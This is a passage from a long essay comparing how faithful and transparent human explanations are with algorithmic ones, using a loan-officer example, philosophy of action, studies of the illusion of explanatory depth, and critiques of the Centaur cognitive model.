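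The evidence supports Norvig's claim that an explanation may not be the true one, but testing Hinton's stronger claim would require a representative sample of everyday decisions, which nobody in this debate has used. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and Johansson and colleagues used a conjuring trick. Morris and colleagues put every attribute in a table and told people to watch themselves choose. The low and high figures are both real, but they come from opposite ends of the range of situations, and most hiring and lending decisions probably lie in between.

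## What does a person's explanation offer besides a report of causes?

Experiments on self-report score an explanation by how well it matches the causes of a person's behaviour. But a loan officer who explains a refusal is also defending it, telling the applicant something about lending, and indicating how she will treat the next application. Her explanation might do all this even if it names the wrong cause. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about the closely related question of whether a reason has to be a cause.

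### Reasons and causes

Miller's (2017) *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research on how people explain things to each other, borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two senses of "why?", which are "how come?" and "what for?". Physical and chemical processes made planets round for no purpose, while designers made ball bearings round for a reason. Both questions apply to a loan refusal. An answer to "how come?" describes the process that led to the refusal, down to the loan officer's neurons if necessary, and an answer to "what for?" describes what she was trying to achieve. Hinton's remark that people can't explain how they work is about the process, so it leaves open whether they can state their purposes.

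Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) centres on the question about purposes. She held that an action is intentional if "why?" applies to it in the sense where the answer gives a reason for acting. Suppose someone knocks a cup off a table because he thought he saw a face at the window and jumped. He can name the cause, but he had no reason to knock it off. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down to pump water, and pumps the water to poison the people in a house. These answers to "why?" redescribe his action by its aim, without mentioning his nerves or muscles.

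Anscombe also thought that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. She compared a man who shops from a list with a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists say butter but the man bought margarine, he made a mistake in shopping and the detective made one in recording. The self-report experiments treat explanations as records like the detective's. But when someone states a plan or says what she is doing, her words are more like the shopping list. This distinction supports the explanations of Lipton's conference speakers, who had a plan. It gives much less support to a loan officer's explanation of yesterday's refusal, because the decision has already been made and the officer can only report it correctly or incorrectly.

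When Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many philosophers believed that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they thought that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite the decision as a cause. Davidson did more than anyone to overturn this view. He analysed a reason as a favourable attitude to some kind of action plus a belief that the action is of that kind. The loan officer's reason for refusing an application, for example, is that she wants to avoid bad loans and believes that refusing this application would avoid one.

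A person can have a reason to do something, do it, and still have acted for a different reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* notes that we have many reasons for acting as we did, but only one of them is the reason we did it. Davidson argued that this is the reason that caused the action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he held that reasons explain actions just insofar as they cause them.

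Davidson's opponents suggested other meanings for the "because", some of which are listed in the University of Notre Dame lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*. Giving a reason might just describe the action, put it in context or fit it into a pattern. But a reason that played no part in the decision can do all of these equally well. According to the notes, Davidson also stated only necessary conditions for acting intentionally. He later gave an example to show that they are not sufficient. A climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and the thought that he could let go unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the man to fall, but the climber does not drop him on purpose.

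Davidson held that a person can know what caused an event without knowing the mechanism. Someone who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it, although she could not state a law that predicts which blows break which windows. If that is right, an officer can correctly name the cause of her decision while knowing nothing about her brain.

### A good reason that was not the real one

Suppose the bank lets officers refuse anyone who has missed a payment. An officer refuses a woman with one missed payment and gives that as the reason, but would have approved her if she had spoken with a different accent. Davidson's account implies that the missed payment justifies the refusal under the bank's policy, but that the officer's claim to have refused her because of it is false. An experimenter could in principle test that claim by changing the accent and keeping the file the same.

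Anscombe could also reject the officer's answer, since an officer who was really getting rid of someone she disliked was not protecting the bank from a bad risk. But Anscombe would not say that the answer fails because it names the wrong cause. She allowed that other people can check such answers to some extent. They would presumably look at the rest of the officer's conduct, such as whether she approves other applicants with one missed payment or only searched the file after making up her mind. An auditor would want both kinds of evidence, but only Davidson says plainly that the evidence bears on whether the stated reason caused the decision.

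The shoppers who chose the right-most stockings fare better under the two accounts. A shopper wanted to name the best pair and believed that this was the best pair, and her desire and belief made her point to it. Her stated reason, quality, can therefore pass Davidson's test, which doesn't require her to know where the belief came from. Anscombe would count position as a cause and not as a reason, so a shopper can leave it out of a list of reasons without error, though she would still be wrong to flatly deny its influence. Neither account can justify the explanations of the people who praised the earrings of a woman they had turned down, because they were giving reasons for a choice they had not made.

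This makes Davidson's condition weaker than it first appears. An officer might dislike an applicant's accent and, without noticing, judge her missed payment more harshly because of it. The officer sincerely believes that the applicant is a bad risk and refuses her for that reason. The officer's explanation meets the condition, but the applicant learns nothing from it about the prejudice behind the refusal.

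### What people want to know when they ask why

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications and concluded that people rarely ask why something happened, full stop. They ask why it happened instead of something else, which he calls the foil, and a good answer depends on the foil they have in mind. The bank's loan rule shows how. The rule refused an applicant on 40,000 with two missed payments and two years in her job, who scored 4 when she needed 5. Here are three people she might compare herself with:

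| Compared with | Income | Missed payments | Years in job | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her neighbour | 40,000 | 1 | 2 | 7 | You missed a second payment |
| Her sister | 50,000 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Your income is lower |
| Her colleague | 40,000 | 2 | 4 | 6 | You have spent less time in your job |

All three answers are faithful to the rule, although they give different reasons for the same refusal. So an officer who gives one reason to the applicant and another to her manager is not necessarily making things up.

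Miller found that people also select one or two causes of an event from what may be an infinite number, and hardly ever expect the complete cause. He points out that the causes of a physical event go back to the Big Bang, yet most adults can tell a child why a bouncing ball eventually stops. He also found that people fit the explanation to what they think the listener already believes, and that listeners find statistics less satisfying than causes. "Most people with your record fall behind" is a poor answer unless the officer can add why.

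A short explanation with gaps can be good by everyday standards and faithful in what it includes. Miller adopts the philosopher David Lewis's view that to explain an event is to provide *some* information about its causal history. But choosing which causes to mention also makes it possible to mislead, as Miller recognises when he says that cognitive biases influence the selection. Suppose a bank officer refuses only people who have both a missed payment and the wrong accent. If an applicant asks why she was refused, "because of your missed payment" is true, and it correctly explains why the bank treated her differently from someone with the same accent and no missed payments. But she probably wants to know why it treated her differently from other people with one missed payment, and the true answer to that is her accent.

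### Explanations that help even if partly made up

The philosopher Victoria McGeer has argued since the 1990s that describing one's own mind is partly a way of making commitments. On her view, people who say what they believe, want or value also commit themselves to acting accordingly. They adjust their behaviour to fit what they have said, and other people hold them to it. If the officer tells an applicant that she can overlook one missed payment but not two, a colleague can object when she refuses the next applicant over a single one. She may have invented the principle on the spot, which would make it a poor record of how she reached the first decision, but it can still guide her later decisions, like the shopping list in Anscombe's example.

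Some experimental evidence supports this. Strandberg and colleagues, in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), asked 140 people for their political opinions and secretly reversed some of the answers before showing them back. The participants corrected only half of the reversals. A week later their opinions had moved towards the false answers, and asking participants to argue for those answers had made the shift considerably larger.

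The study also illustrates a problem, because committing to an invented reason only helps if the reason is a good one. An officer also can't correct an influence she doesn't know about. If accents affect her without her noticing, she can sincerely commit to judging people on their payments and still be harsher to some than to others. Such commitments also work best between people who deal with each other repeatedly. A colleague can notice that the officer has broken her own rule, but a refused applicant sees one decision and has nothing to compare it with. Even if the officer keeps her commitment perfectly, her reason becomes true of her later decisions, which doesn't help the applicant who heard it first.

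In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people produce reasons mainly to justify themselves and to persuade others. This would explain why people easily find arguments for their own side and rarely check them, yet are quite good at spotting flaws in other people's. In one experiment, Trouche and colleagues (2016) had people argue for their answers to reasoning problems, then showed them one of their own arguments as if it came from someone else. More than half of those who didn't recognize the argument as their own rejected it.

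One objection is that people also weigh reasons when they are alone and have nobody to impress. Mercier and Sperber can reply that people are rehearsing for an audience they expect to face later, but this makes the theory harder to test, since almost any private thought might be a rehearsal. The theory doesn't imply that stated reasons are false. If listeners can check them and remember who misled them, the truth is often the safest justification. Where listeners can't check, we should expect plausible reasons, whether or not they are faithful. A bank's customers mostly can't check, so the theory gives more support to Norvig than to Lipton. A justification is still useful to the listener, because it puts forward a standard. An applicant who is refused can dispute whether the standard is a good one and whether she really fails it, without knowing what went on in the bank officer's mind.

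Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that an explanation can be useful even when it misreports what caused the action. Someone acts from habit, instinct or social norms, and only afterwards makes up beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible. Cushman calls the result a useful fiction. Habits and instincts often contain information that the person has never put into words, and working out what would make the action sensible can bring that information out, so that she can use it in later reasoning.

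Suppose an officer with twenty years' experience feels uneasy about an application and refuses it. Looking afterwards for a justification, she thinks that people who demand an answer the same day are often in trouble elsewhere. This belief may not be what made her uneasy, but if she has seen many such people default, it may be true, and she can now check it, teach it to a trainee or decide that it is unfair. Her unease might equally have come from the applicant's accent, in which case she would have been looking for a respectable belief to support a prejudice, and could well have found one. Cushman's mechanism passes on whatever the habit contains, so its value depends on how the person acquired the habit.

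Several of the replies published with Cushman's article dispute its central claim. Thomas and Sarnecka argue that rationalising sometimes leads to more adaptive decisions by making people's beliefs *less* accurate. Altay and Mercier (2020) agree that rationalising is a biological adaptation, but find no evidence that it improves reasoning or decisions. They think it protects people's reputations, and changes their behaviour because their peers hold them to account. This is close to McGeer's view of how reasons come to bind people, with reputation as the motive. Veit, Dewhurst and colleagues (2020), in *The rationale of rationalization*, like the phrase "useful fiction" but complain that Cushman leaves it unclear whether beliefs and desires are real or part of the fiction. If they are part of it, even a sincere and careful explanation is partly fiction, and the word can no longer be used to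 distinguish bad explanations from good ones.

A more basic doubt is that people may rationalise less often than Cushman supposes when he proposes a function for it. Stafford's reply is titled *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, and the results on self-report give this doubt some support, since people choosing between homes described their own priorities rather accurately and did not need to invent them.

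McGeer, Mercier and Sperber, and Cushman could all be partly right, because one explanation can protect a reputation, commit the speaker and teach her something. None of them shows that made-up explanations are as good as true ones. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know what caused the refusal, and a useful fiction would not tell her.

### How robust is people's knowledge of the world?

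Lipton's first argument was that people draw on a "robust knowledge" of society and the physical world to explain their actions. Fifteen years earlier, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had found that people understand how things work less well than they think. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and had them rate how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

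Their first study had only 16 participants, all Yale students, but other researchers have replicated the basic finding many times. The size of the effect is less certain. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) added a comparison group that explained nothing and copied out a description of a bedroom instead. In an experiment with 327 people and six devices, the average rating fell from 3.47 to 3.11 for the device people had explained, and from 3.56 to 3.37 among those who had copied the description. So about half of the 0.36 drop came from rating the same things twice, or from something else unrelated to explaining.

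People who explained one device also lowered their ratings of the five they had not explained, from 3.47 to 3.03. Failing at one explanation probably made them feel less knowledgeable in general, since trying to explain a zipper can't have revealed gaps in their knowledge of helicopters. In a third experiment, with 264 people, the topics included how snow forms and how trade with China affects the average American. Ratings of the topic people explained fell by 0.21, compared with 0.15 in the group that copied text.

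These figures may understate the illusion, because Meyers and colleagues changed the original procedure. Wilson notes in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* that they had people re-rate all the items on one page instead of re-rating each item straight after explaining it. Wilson also mentions an alternative explanation, regression to the mean, which is the tendency of extreme ratings to move towards the average when a measurement is repeated. This could account for some individual changes, but it should raise low ratings as well as lower high ones, so it does not easily explain why a whole group's average falls.

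A bigger limitation is that the ratings measure confidence. A drop shows that people think they know less than they previously thought, but it is little evidence of how much they actually know. A test of knowledge is a better measure of that. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) cites a study by Rebecca Lawson in which most people, including many experts, could not correctly draw or identify the position of a bicycle's frame, pedals and chain.

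Zemla and Corral's own experiments suggest that some of the overconfidence comes from misunderstanding the question. They asked 329 students to rate, out of 7, how well they understood how 41 devices work. Students who saw a picture of each device in one piece gave an average rating of 5.37, while those who saw its parts exposed gave 4.22. The gap appeared for every device except a spray bottle. Apparently many people who say they know how a stapler works mean that they know how to use one. As Zemla and Corral note, a partial understanding is often enough. Someone who couldn't draw a bicycle can still ride one, and notice that it won't go because the chain has come loose.

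How much the illusion of explanatory depth matters for Lipton's argument depends on which kind of knowledge an explanation of an action draws on. Rozenblit and Keil found a much smaller illusion, or none, for facts, for procedures such as cooking pasta and for narratives such as the plot of a film. The conference speakers in Lipton's example only needed to know that one writes a paper, submits it, waits for the reviewers and books a flight. That is a procedure, or perhaps a narrative, and describing it doesn't require understanding how an aircraft flies, so the illusion hardly affects the example. It does count against Lipton's description of what the speakers know, because "the dynamics by which our society and the physical world operate" sounds like the sort of mechanism that people overestimate their understanding of.

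The loan officer is somewhere in between. She needs to know that people who miss payments often miss more, and she may have seen it happen for years. If the applicant asks how a rise in interest rates leads to missed payments, she may soon run out of detail, and her training does not guarantee that she will realise this beforehand. *The Curse of Expertise* reports that people with more education accurately judged their ability to explain familiar topics, except for topics from the subject they had studied at university, where they too overestimated themselves.

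Keil has since described people's understanding in a way that suits Lipton's purposes better than the word "robust". In *Folkscience* (2003), Keil says that people have skeletal frameworks of expectations, which they fill in on the spot when they need a theory, and that they rely on others who know more. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010), he adds that lay understanding is coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, but that scientists may not be so different, and science works anyway. Lipton was probably right about most everyday actions if "robust" means reliable enough to act on, but he was wrong if it means detailed.

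Even detailed knowledge of the world would not make people's explanations of themselves faithful. If people work out plausible reasons from what they know and mistake this for introspection, as Nisbett and Wilson thought, then someone who knows a lot about lending will just give more convincing reasons than someone who knows little. Lipton's argument therefore supports the claim that people can give sensible explanations, but he needs separate evidence that these explanations describe what led to their decisions.

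Explanations that draw on knowledge of the world still have an advantage, because other people can check that part of them. When the officer says that a second missed payment usually means the applicant is short of money, the bank can look at its old loans to see if she is right. It doesn't have to know whether the thought influenced her.

However, giving reasons may do little to reveal the gaps in that knowledge. Zemla and Corral describe a study of political policies in which explaining how a policy would work lowered people's ratings of their understanding, while listing reasons for supporting it did not. (The study's better-known claim, that explaining policies makes people's opinions more moderate, is in doubt. FORRT's page on *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, part of a catalogue of repeated experiments, records two failed attempts to reproduce the study.)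 An officer who only has to say why she refused people may never find out how little she knows about why people default.

### What it shows that everybody asks for reasons

Lipton's other argument was that people who say humans can't explain their actions still ask for explanations. This is inconsistent only if they think the explanations are worthless. Norvig doesn't, since he said that explanations are good to have. He could ask his colleagues for their reasons, use the answers to decide what to check next, and still believe that many of the answers are false.

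An explanation that names the wrong cause can still show whether a decision is defensible, whether the person who made it understands her job, and what she is willing to commit herself to. It can also contain useful advice. If a loan officer tells a refused applicant that one missed payment would have been acceptable, and the bank honours this when the applicant reapplies, the advice was good whatever caused the first refusal.

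The fact that people keep asking for explanations is also some evidence that explanations are accurate, though it is weak and uneven. People who live or work together soon learn whose explanations they can rely on. If an employee keeps blaming the bus and the buses keep running on time, his manager will stop believing him. If nearly all explanations were like that, people would presumably learn to ignore them. But this learning needs feedback. An applicant who gets one letter from a bank never sees the other files or hears how the officer talks about her afterwards, so she has no way to tell a faithful reason from a plausible one. She will ask anyway because she wants a reason, so her asking is not evidence that the one she gets is true.

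## Is a human decision-maker transparent?

An applicant who can't tell a faithful reason from a plausible one might prefer to ignore the reasons and examine whatever produced the decision. She could do that in a minute with the bank's loan rule, but Lipton denied that anyone could do it with a person. He applied this to the parts of a judgement, the judgement as a whole (simulatability) and how the person learned to judge that way (algorithmic transparency). The parts raise separate problems, but the other two levels can be compared fairly directly with what engineers know about models.

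### Working through the steps

A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, with something like 100 trillion connections between them. Going through every connection once, at one per second without a break, would take about three million years. Missing information is a bigger obstacle than time. To work through the loan rule, a clerk needs the weights and the applicant's figures. Nobody has the equivalent for a loan officer, because no instrument can read the strength of every connection in a living brain, and her inputs include the applicant's voice and whatever she remembers of earlier applicants.

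A large neural network also fails Lipton's test. A person working through one parameter per second would need about 2,200 years to produce a single word of output from a model with 70 billion parameters. But for the network, the list of steps exists, and a computer can carry them out.

People can make simulatable decisions when they follow a written procedure. If a clerk works through the loan rule on paper, the steps that matter are written down and a colleague can repeat them, even though the clerk's brain is as opaque as anyone's. Lipton's remark that people exhibit none of these forms of transparency is therefore a little too sweeping. It does hold when the procedure calls for judgement, for example by telling the clerk to consider whether an applicant seems reliable.

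### Predicting people

People can often predict each other's decisions from some knowledge of their pattern, without knowing the brain mechanism behind them. A colleague who knows that the loan officer wants to avoid bad loans and believes missed payments are a warning sign can predict that she will refuse someone who has missed three. This kind of prediction works well for routine behaviour but badly for influences that people don't expect, such as the effect of bystanders on whether someone helps.

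The word "simulate" causes some confusion here. Lipton's simulatability means being able to repeat a decision-maker's steps, but psychologists also say a model simulates people if it makes similar choices, however it arrives at them.

A language model called Centaur simulates people in the psychologists' sense. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, transcribed 160 psychology experiments into plain text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B further on this text. They kept Llama's parameters unchanged and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained the model on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest.

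Centaur gives each option a probability. The researchers scored it by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the option the person chose. A perfect prediction scores 0, and a coin toss between two options scores 0.69. Centaur averaged 0.44, equivalent to giving the person's choice a probability of about 64%. Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58. Models that psychologists designed for particular kinds of experiment averaged 0.56, equivalent to a probability of about 57%, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. It also did better on some experiments it had not trained on. For example, when magic carpets replaced the spaceships in a familiar decision game, Centaur scored 0.51 and the psychologists' model scored 0.61.

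The comparison probably overstates Centaur's advantage somewhat. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that psychologists usually fit their models to each person separately, whereas this comparison used one set of parameters for everybody. Even taken at face value, the scores don't make the participants any more transparent. Someone who wants to know why a participant will choose the left-hand option can inspect Centaur's more than 70 billion parameters, but the model is opaque too, whereas the colleague who made a prediction about the loan officer could at least give a reason for it.

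### What Centaur's critics say

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues accept that Centaur predicts choices better than its rivals, but argue that successful prediction does not imply successful explanation. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) give a reason in *Not Even Wrong*. A serious theory of memory rules out some results, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones. They think Centaur could learn to reproduce even those results if someone trained it on them. A model that could fit almost any pattern doesn't explain why people show the pattern they do.

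According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers's team found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times also differed considerably from a person's. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that it recalled more digits than a person would and responded with superhuman speed.

Namazova and colleagues tested whether Centaur could produce a whole series of choices by itself, without seeing a person's earlier choices. In one game, the first of two options pays off 80% of the time and the second 20%, and after 50 turns the odds swap. People notice after a few turns and switch. A model that merely predicts "the same as last time" will be right on most turns, but if it plays the game itself it may never switch. Centaur predicted choices in this game better than Llama did, yet when it played for itself it switched less clearly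 than Llama, and in some runs it didn't switch at all. (The choices it had to predict came from a standard learning model and not from people.)

Binz and colleagues had run a similar test on a different game. Centaur earned about as many points as people did (54.1 against 52.8) and explored its options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues tried the same game and found that Centaur, unlike people, did not adjust its choices to the number of turns left. Two players can earn similar totals by making quite different choices, but these results are still hard to reconcile completely.

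In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) replaced the instructions Centaur read on four tasks with an order to answer J every time, whatever the rest of the text contained. On all four tasks, Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the psychologists' models did. Even when Liu and Ding deleted everything except the participant's past choices, Centaur still beat those models on two tasks. They conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

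The order to answer J is weaker evidence than it seems, because the transcript still showed a participant who pressed other keys, and a good predictor should expect someone who has ignored an order so far to keep ignoring it. Centaur also did best with the original instructions, so it made some use of them. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who thinks the study doesn't refute the broader programme but does "shift the burden of proof".

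Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, found that other language models could come close to Centaur's fit on one of its main tasks when given only information about how the task works, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. If several models fit the same choices about equally well, the fit can't show that any one of them works as a person does. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) describes Centaur as finishing stories about somebody in an experiment, and says one can admire how well it does this and still deny that it is a general model of the mind.

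Binz and colleagues found one way to use Centaur's predictions to understand people's choices. In an experiment they re-analysed, people chose between two products that four experts had each rated positively or negatively. A second language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis from the transcripts that people chose the product with more positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed, where people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings, apparently because a more reliable expert liked it. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, which scored 71.7.

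Anyone can follow the new rule, and it fits as well as Centaur does. The researchers used Centaur to learn which choices were predictable, and they found the explanation themselves. Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, from the institute where Binz works, is less accurate in presenting Centaur as combining transparent explanation with reliable prediction. Like the fitted weights in the studies of rented homes, the researchers' rule describes a pattern and not a mechanism.

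### How the decision-maker learned

Fitting a linear model is about as well understood as learning gets. Suppose the bank wants to predict how many payments a borrower will miss after getting a loan (y) from the number she missed before (x), using y = wx. Three past borrowers missed 1, 2 and 3 payments before their loans and 2, 3 and 7 afterwards. The standard method picks the weight w that makes the total squared error as small as possible:

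E(w) = (2 − w)² + (3 − 2w)² + (7 − 3w)² = 14w² − 58w + 62

The graph of E is a bowl with one lowest point, at w = 58/28, or about 2.07, so everyone who fits this model to these borrowers will get the same weight, wherever they start the search. Lipton valued such proofs because they also hold for unseen data, which gives the bank some confidence about retraining the model later.

The error of a neural network doesn't have such a simple shape, so training can end with different weights depending on the random starting values and the order of the examples. Lipton wrote in 2016 that the methods for training networks were powerful but "we don't understand how they work". Theorists have since proved that training will make certain very wide networks fit their data, but these proofs don't show what rule a network has learned.

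Engineers can nevertheless record everything that happened during training. Binz and colleagues published their settings for Centaur, whose training took one pass through the data and about five days on a single processor. Another team could repeat that training, or leave out one experiment and see what changes. Outsiders can do this only for the last stage of training, because Meta released Llama's parameters but not the text it learned from.

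Psychologists also have mathematical models of how people learn. In one of the best known, the Rescorla–Wagner model, a person's estimate V of how good an option is moves part of the way towards each new result r:

new V = old V + α(r − old V)

The learning rate α determines how far the estimate V moves after each outcome. Suppose a new loan officer has a neutral opinion of restaurant owners (V = 0.5) and a learning rate of 0.5. The first owner she lends to repays (r = 1), so her estimate rises to 0.75. The second defaults (r = 0), and it falls to 0.375. If the default had come first, the estimate would have fallen to 0.25 and then risen to 0.625. So even if this simple model were exactly right, two officers with the same learning rate and the same two customers could end up with opposite opinions of restaurant owners because they met the customers in a different order.

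To work out how a real officer came to judge as she does, someone would need to know which cases she noticed over twenty years, in what order, and what she concluded from each. Nobody kept that record, and she can't repeat her career with different customers. She can name her teachers and show her training manual, which helps a little but leaves out most of what she learned from experience.

### What an investigator can do with a model but not with a person

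A large network and a person are both opaque at these two levels, but an investigator can do much more with the network. Suppose an applicant thinks the bank refused her because of her neighbourhood. If a model made the decision, an auditor can change only the neighbourhood in her application and run it again. If the answer changes, the neighbourhood made the difference in her case. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the auditor may have to run each version many times, but the model will have no memory of the earlier runs unless someone gives it one.

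An officer who sees the same file twice may remember it. She may also guess what the auditor is looking for, or be more tired the second time. The auditor could show different versions to different officers, but this would show how neighbourhood affects officers' decisions on average, not whether it affected the decision about this applicant. The stocking study had the same limitation.

The tests of Centaur show how useful this access is. Namazova and colleagues cleared the model's input before each simulated participant, started it from 32 different random settings, and could then pick out the runs that never switched. Liu and Ding deleted instructions from the model's input, whereas researchers can't make a person forget instructions she has already read.

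Brain scans give some access to what happens inside a person, but it is crude. When Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with scans of people playing a decision game, they divided the outer layer of the brain into 100 regions and averaged the activity within each. Centaur's internal activity predicted these averages better than Llama's. But Da Pelo and colleagues report that models without training on such tasks can also agree closely with brain activity, so we can learn little from the match about how either the brain or the model works.

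Access to a model also depends on its owner. In 2013, an American named Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent and received a six-year sentence, partly because an algorithm had rated him likely to reoffend. He appealed, arguing that nobody could find out how the algorithm had rated him because it was proprietary. A defendant in such a case has no more access to the algorithm than to the judge's brain, although a court or legislature could in principle order the company to disclose how the algorithm works.

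Even complete access to a system doesn't guarantee understanding. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscientists' methods to a classic computer chip, which engineers understand at every level. They used a simulation in which they could record or change anything on the chip. When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found some that were necessary for one video game but not for others. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that these transistors specialise in that game, when they perform some basic operation that the game happens to need. The methods revealed structure in the data but not how the chip's operations are organised.

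*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* makes a similar point with a parable. A neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers that have been damaged with a hammer. She correctly concludes that the video card is necessary for the display, but she still has no idea how a computer works.

Jonas and Kording could tell that their analysis of the chip had failed because its designers knew how it worked. Nobody designed the computation inside a trained network, so nobody can check an explanation of it in that way. An auditor therefore gains less than it might seem from being able to read all the network's parameters, but being able to rerun it helps a lot. The auditor can change the neighbourhood in an application and see whether the decision changes, without understanding the parameters.

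### Why people seem easier to understand

If people are so opaque, it is odd that human decisions worry us less than algorithmic ones. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner argue in *The Human Black-Box* (2022) that people overestimate their understanding of other people's decisions more than their understanding of algorithms. This extends the illusion of explanatory depth from everyday devices such as zippers to human decision-makers such as judges.

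Three online experiments each had about 400 participants. Some participants read about a judge estimating whether a prisoner would reoffend, a recruiter assessing video interviews, or a radiologist looking for osteoarthritis in scans. Others read about an algorithm that did the same job. Half of each group rated how well they understood the process, from 1 to 7. The other half had to explain the process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they didn't know something, before giving the same rating.

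| Decision | Rated without explaining: human | Rated without explaining: algorithm | Rated after explaining: human | Rated after explaining: algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Video interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Medical scans | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Having to explain lowered the ratings by 2.13 points for the judge and by 0.93 for the algorithm doing the same job. The other two experiments gave a similar result. Different people gave the ratings before and after, so the drop was not caused by people answering the same question twice.

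Bonezzi and colleagues think that much of this comes from projection. We imagine how we would make the decision ourselves and assume that other people decide similarly, but we are less inclined to assume this of an algorithm. To test this, they told some of 400 new participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether someone will reoffend, and told others that people find it very hard. Those told it was easy lost more confidence after trying to explain the judge's process (1.38 points) than the algorithm's (0.72). Among those told it was hard, the drops were 0.48 for the judge and 0.91 for the algorithm, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants' ratings of how well they understood their own way of judging the risk also correlated more strongly with their ratings for the judge (0.76) than with those for the algorithm (0.48).

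In another experiment, participants who first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist rated their understanding of radiologists at 3.25, compared with 4.17 for those who had not. The exercise did not significantly change how much participants overrated their understanding of the algorithm.

These results are good evidence that the feeling of understanding a judge is a poor guide to how judges decide. Projection can also carry over a person's mistaken beliefs about herself. A participant who believes that first impressions don't affect her will presumably expect the same of a recruiter. But the experiments did not check anyone's explanation against how judges or recruiters decide. Projection should sometimes give the right answer, because people resemble each other. Someone who warms to a friendly candidate is probably right to expect a recruiter to do the same. That might be one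 reason a gap of 0.80 remained for recruiters even after participants had tried to explain. Bonezzi and colleagues say that projection accounts for only part of the effect.

They also mention three experiments in which people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. An illusion of understanding is one possible cause of this double standard. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, suggests that people may trust judges because judges have come through a long and competitive career, and that an algorithm with a proven record might earn the same trust.

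Lipton was right that people are not transparent, either as a whole or in how they learned, except where they follow a procedure that someone else could carry out. The loan rule is more transparent at both levels. A large network is not much more transparent than a person if the test is whether anyone understands it, and an applicant it has refused should not expect its owner to know how it works. She can reasonably ask for a rerun of her application with one thing changed, which no loan officer can give her.

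## Are human judgements and explanations simple?

Nobody can follow a large network, partly because of its size. Lipton said that people are not parsimonious in parameters either. Human decisions and explanations may still be simple.

### Counting parameters

The bank's loan rule has four parameters. A real credit scorecard, which gives points for each answer on an application form, might have fifty or a hundred. Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, about a hundred times as many.

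These counts aren't quite comparable, because a parameter is a single number, while a connection between neurons can change from moment to moment and might take several numbers to describe. On the other hand, much of the brain has little to do with lending. About four fifths of its neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. But even if only one connection in a million affected the officer's loan decisions, that would still be 100 million connections, so Lipton is right by a wide margin.

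What follows from this is much less clear, because a network with a billion parameters could learn to refuse every loan applicant who has missed a payment and ignore everything else. Its decisions would then depend on a single cue. To find out how many cues a person uses, researchers have to look at that person's decisions.

### Counting cues

They usually do this by policy capturing, as in the rented-home studies, and make up cases in which the cues vary independently. Suppose a loan officer rates eight invented applicants from 0 (certain refusal) to 10 (certain approval):

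| High income | No missed payments | Long time in job | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 9 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 4 |
| Yes | No | No | 3 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| No | Yes | No | 6 |
| No | No | Yes | 2 |
| No | No | No | 2 |

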